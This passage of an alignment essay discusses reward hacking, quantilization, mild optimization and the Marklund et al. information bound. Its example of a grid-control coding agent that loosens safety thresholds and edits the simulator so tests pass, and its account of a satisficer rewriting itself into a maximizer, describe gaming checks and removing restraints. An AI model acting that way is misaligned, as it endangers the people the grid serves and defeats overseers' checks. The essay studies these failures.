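| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary training and the audited runs look equally successful when measured by the proxy. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction that skipped the projection did at least as well in the end, reaching 96.1% correct when a quarter of the accepted answers were audited. With full auditing, the projection mainly sped up progress. After five rounds, 85% of answers on a separate set of prompts were correct with the projection, compared with 66% without it.

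This is strong evidence that a little information about the goal can do what no penalty setting can guarantee, but the test favoured audits. Hacks made up more than half of the accepted answers at the start, so nearly any handful of audits would find some. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were a hack, 72 audits would have about a 7% chance of finding any. Random audits throughout training would probably still catch hacks once they became common, as long as any accepted answer could be chosen for an audit.

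The theory also assumes a fixed verifier, but developers often add tests as they discover flaws. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, reducing hacks no longer guarantees more correct answers. Nobody has yet shown that the correction works on large models or on tasks where checking an answer takes an expert several hours.

The digit task's labels were also certainly correct. An auditor who makes the same mistake as the verifier would mark the hack as correct, and the correction would not remove it.

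## If the target itself is wrong, does mild optimization do more than delay failure?

If everyone who checks a system has the same wrong idea of the goal, the main protection left is to optimize the wrong target less. Some sceptics think this only postpones the harm.

### The argument that restraint only buys time

In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that most plans for aligning AI with human values will fail once optimization becomes strong enough, because they all choose by something observable, which is never quite what people want. He doubted that quantilization would help, since a system that optimizes very little may do no better than picking at random. In the comments he added that mild optimization weakens the bias towards overestimated options but doesn't remove it, so he expected it to help only if the total deviation from the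 goal stays below some finite limit however strong the optimization gets.

One commenter replied that reducing optimization pressure is a real mitigation, and cited Taylor's work on quantilization as a way to build systems that optimize but suffer much less from Goodhart's law. Another observed that someone who helps a friend write a post without trying as hard as possible isn't acting at random.

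A quantilizer picks from the better part of a trusted baseline behaviour, which the comparison with random choice leaves out. In the three-output example, this gave clearly better answers than the baseline did.

Worley's demand for a finite limit is a better test. Quantilization passes it for a single decision, because its limit on harm holds however good the system is at finding high scores. But the limit holds only while q stays fixed, and it may be too high to be useful.

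A commenter on Worley's post also questioned whether overestimation is the real problem. The commenter imagined a superintelligent system that can judge which of two options is better but never estimates how good either one is. Such a system can't overestimate, but it makes the same choices as one that does form estimates, so it does the same damage if its objective is wrong. Worley conceded that the optimizer's curse technically requires a measure, though he suspected that something similar happens with rankings alone. The commenter seems right that a wrong objective is the greater danger, because the curse doesn't by itself imply bad choices.

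### Wrong only at the extremes, or wrong from the start

By the covariance condition, restraint can produce a gain only if the target is broadly right about ordinary cases.

Gans writes a flawed proxy as α·V + (1 − α)·S, where V is the goal, S is a spurious feature and α is the weight on the goal. The covariance between proxy and goal is then

α·Var(V) + (1 − α)·Cov(S, V).

If α is 0.6, this is negative whenever Cov(S, V) is below −1.5·Var(V). This happens, for example, when the spurious feature has twice the standard deviation of the goal and a correlation of −0.8 with it. So a proxy can be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, even if it gives the goal most of the weight.

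Suppose a basketball club wants players who help the team but ranks recruits by how often they shoot. If the most frequent shooters are selfish players who make the team worse, signing the top shooter out of ten is worse than signing someone at random, and signing the top shooter out of a hundred is probably worse still. Restraint reduces the loss, but the club would do best to ignore the ranking.

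This kind of mistake is at least easier to detect than a flaw at the extremes, if someone can judge the goal in ordinary cases. If proxy and goal are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random samples of 50 baseline outputs will show a positive correlation. If the correlation is −0.1, about a quarter of samples will. But a sample of 50 probably won't include any of the rare outputs that matter under strong optimization.

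### How much information a safe target needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the sceptical view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, a designer fixes such an objective in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how its environment works and does whatever maximizes the score.

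They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained network for a brain and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen objective, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes, so the danger comes from competence.

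One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. Its objective rewards having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix either flaw after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

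Their toy case shows why. It has an infinite numbered list of outcomes, each of which is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, independently of the others. Suppose both probabilities are 0.1%. Most policies are harmless, so an agent that picks one at random gets a safe outcome 95% of the time. A very capable agent instead finds out which outcomes are attainable and brings about the one the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about the goal, that outcome is safe only 0.1% of the time.

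The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which outcomes are attainable. Putting one safe outcome at the top achieves little, because there is a 99.9% chance that the agent can't reach it. The designer needs to put about 2,300 safe outcomes at the top to have a 90% chance that at least one is attainable. Identifying each takes about 10 bits, since only one outcome in a thousand is safe, so the whole list takes about 23,000 bits.

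A cleverer scheme could use fewer bits, but the theorem sets a minimum. If the agent has to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a)·[v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the goal. With v at 0.9, the expression in brackets is 8.5, so the minimum is 8,500 bits.

The proof gives every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000 and supposes that only the outcomes with one randomly chosen label are attainable. The agent will take the highest-ranked outcome with that label. Since the designer doesn't know which label will be chosen, the top outcome has to be safe for about 90% of the labels. Raising the chance of safety from 0.1% to 90% takes 8.5 bits per label. The outcomes are independent, so information about those with one label doesn't help with the others, and the total is 1,000 times 8.5 bits.

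The general theorem has the same form, but s becomes slightly more than the average value that a very capable agent achieves with an arbitrary objective, and a becomes the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the minimum rises to 8.5 million bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons, 28 times the number in the largest training set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. Collecting that many would be expensive but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for the coding agent. They suggest that one complete record of the agent's future observations could take terabytes to describe, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such records.

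The estimate of terabytes seems too high unless safe records are extraordinarily rare. The theorem concerns the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the number needed to describe that outcome in full. If one record in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about 10 bits, however long the records were.

### Does the theorem apply to real objectives?

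The least realistic assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, a designer who learns that a blackout at noon is bad learns nothing about a blackout at 12:01. People and trained networks generalize from one case to similar ones, so they can learn about many more outcomes from the same information about the goal.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that a becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that grouping may not reduce the requirement much, because a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances.

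That argument depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable together or independently. Suppose each outcome is attainable one time in a million and a group contains ten million outcomes. If they are all attainable or unattainable together, the minimum remains 8.5 million bits. If each is attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them more than 99.99% of the time, and the minimum falls to about 8.5 bits.

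Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. A capable agent could almost certainly keep the lights on, and there are many ways to do it. But some involve disabling safety thresholds, and the designer has to identify those ways before a blackout occurs. The theorem therefore explains well why fixed objectives can be dangerous, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much information a particular system would need.

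It also assumes that the agent understands its environment completely and that nobody updates the objective. Many current AI systems stop learning before people use them and may not pursue a fixed objective after that. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

### When a poor proxy is better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline picks at random among the best policies anyone could choose without information about the environment or the goal. The agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from that baseline. For any information limit above zero, there is a proxy within the limit and a λ above zero for which the agent does better than the baseline, as long as the baseline policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

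Mild optimization can beat choosing at random even when the proxy carries very little information about true value. Suppose two policies look equally promising, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. The designer has a hint about which is better, and it is right 60% of the time, which amounts to only 0.03 bits of information. If the proxy scores the policy favoured by the hint 1 and the other 0, then at λ = 1 the agent picks the favoured policy 73% of the time. Its expected value is 0.546, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random.

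A hint that is right only 40% of the time contains the same 0.03 bits of information about the goal. If the designer trusts it, the expected value falls to 0.454. Only one of the two proxies helps, so the designer can't tell from the amount of information whether mild optimization will do good.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but the designer's own proxy may not be suitable, and the improvement may be too small to matter. The theorem also gives no method for finding the right λ. Gans's three-output example fits the Goldilocks pattern, but finding its peak required knowing the true qualities.

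*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on optimization because errors in specifying, learning and optimizing an objective are inevitable in general-purpose AI, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't tell developers where to set the limit. If the breaking point is unknown, any limit that allows some optimization might already be past it.

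### Small risks add up

Even a well-chosen limit usually applies to one decision at a time. In the earlier example, with a baseline risk of one in a million and sampling from the top 1%, the quantilization bound allows one disaster in ten thousand actions. After a thousand actions, the total risk could be nearly 10%. After ten thousand, the expected number of disasters could reach one, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A system used a million times a day would reach ten thousand actions in under 15 minutes.

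The baseline would accumulate risk too, but a hundred times more slowly, reaching about 1% over the same ten thousand actions. Quantilization delays the harm compared with unlimited optimization, which might choose the disastrous action immediately, but it may bring the harm forward compared with the baseline.

People can keep the total risk down by optimizing less as the number of actions grows. Let p be the baseline risk per action, N the number of actions, R the total risk they will accept, and q the top fraction of actions the quantilizer samples from. The bound requires q to be at least N·p/R. If p is one in a million and R is 5%, then for ten thousand actions the quantilizer has to sample from the top 20% instead of the top 1%. For fifty thousand actions, q reaches 1, which means no optimization. A value of q that is safe for an experiment may therefore be far too low for a product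 that runs for years.

This calculation assumes that each action carries a separate risk, but some disasters require several steps. Suppose a disaster requires five, and the baseline takes each step one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The baseline then completes all five once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that samples each action separately from the top 1% can make every step up to a hundred times as likely, so it could take all five with certainty.

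Ranking and sampling whole plans avoids this, because the cap applies to the combination of actions, so the risk can't exceed one in a hundred million. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests that a planner could still choose its actions one at a time if it took account of the earlier ones at each step. The optimization is then much weaker, because five actions have to share a factor of a hundred that each could previously use in full.

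### Why people or systems might abandon restraint

Restraint also forfeits more benefit as systems become more capable. Marklund and colleagues note that rewarding outcomes is attractive mainly because a designer could reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. An agent that stays close to known behaviour is unlikely to find such a cure. As a very rough guide, Gillen compares a quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth of human behaviour to the most capable person in a thousand. That would be useful, but someone with access to a much stronger system would be tempted to use the stronger one.

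Gillen expects his own method to tempt programmers to switch it off. It permits strong optimization only when the system has very reliable information about the goal, so it would severely limit what the system can do until people get much better at teaching it their values. He quotes an earlier warning that programmers may switch off an inconvenient safeguard in cases that seem safe. The optimizer would then exploit any mistake in their definition of "safe".

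Competition can strengthen the temptation to optimize harder. Suppose two companies sell versions of the model in Gans's example, and buyers see only the proxy score. The company that sets λ near its best value gets a quality of 0.86 and a score of 0.619. If the other raises λ to 200, its quality falls to 0.56, but its score rises to 0.634 and it wins the customers. A company that holds back will therefore lose customers unless buyers learn to measure quality or both companies accept the same limit.

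A restrained system might also remove its own restraint. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this is a danger with satisficers, agents that accept any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. A maximizer's choices have an expected score at least as high as a satisficer's, so if a satisficer can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach the threshold.

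A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, which raises the expected prize to 9. Sally's expected prize can reach her threshold only if she becomes a maximizer, or at least commits in advance to acting like one.

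The example depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally values each prize at no more than 9, her expected score is 8.5 whether she changes or not, so she has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded objective. Such an agent isn't necessarily safe, because it might go to extremes to make getting nine paperclips slightly more certain. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer could build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer has reached its threshold.

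Quantilization seems less vulnerable because, as MIRI notes, building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. The quantilization bound keeps this outcome rare if actions that hand decisions to a maximizer are very rare in the baseline. But software engineers often build optimizers. If 1% of their actions do so, the bound allows a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of those actions to do nothing else. Gillen agrees that a quantilizer might create a maximizer, and tentatively suggests an additional penalty on plans that gain much more power than expected.

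### What delay can buy

Delay is worth more if people use it to correct the target. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in Gao and colleagues' curve, R = d(α − βd). R, the score on the true goal, peaks at 2.5 when d reaches 5, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 10. If nobody improves the proxy, a team that increases d by 1 a month loses the whole gain in ten months, and a team that moves half as fast loses it in twenty.

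Suppose that in month fifteen researchers find a way to halve β. The peak moves to d = 10, where the goal's gain is 5. The slower team reaches that point in month twenty, when it would otherwise have lost its whole gain. The faster team had already lost its whole gain in month ten, and if the damage was irreversible, the better proxy comes too late to help it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest combining restraint with continued learning about what people want. The agent could learn from feedback a designer gives while watching it act, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and directly from its environment. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

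The toy case shows why asking the designer after learning what is attainable might help so much. The designer needs at least 8,500 bits to prepare for a thousand possible sets of attainable outcomes. If the agent finds out what is attainable before asking, the designer has to deal with only one set, and the minimum falls to 8.5 bits. The agent may still have to propose about a thousand outcomes before the designer approves one, and the designer has to recognize safe outcomes reliably. Restraint is useful here because the agent must not act on the old proxy while it waits for answers.

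Restrained systems could also help researchers find a lasting way to align AI. Gillen wants to use them for limited tasks in that research, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem. People would show the system good and bad attempts and rate the results. It wouldn't need a complete account of human values, because it would avoid outcomes unlike those in its training data. He thinks a system can learn when to be uncertain more easily than what people value, since a rule as simple as "be less certain about unfamiliar situations" might be enough. But people can rate only the outcomes they understand, so these systems may stop being useful where the research is hardest.

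Worley remains sceptical mainly because all of this takes time, and he expects AI to improve too quickly for people to notice and correct its deviations. A commenter replied that the first superhuman systems might level off far short of unlimited optimization. If they do, restraint has to work only up to that level, and people would have longer to improve the target.
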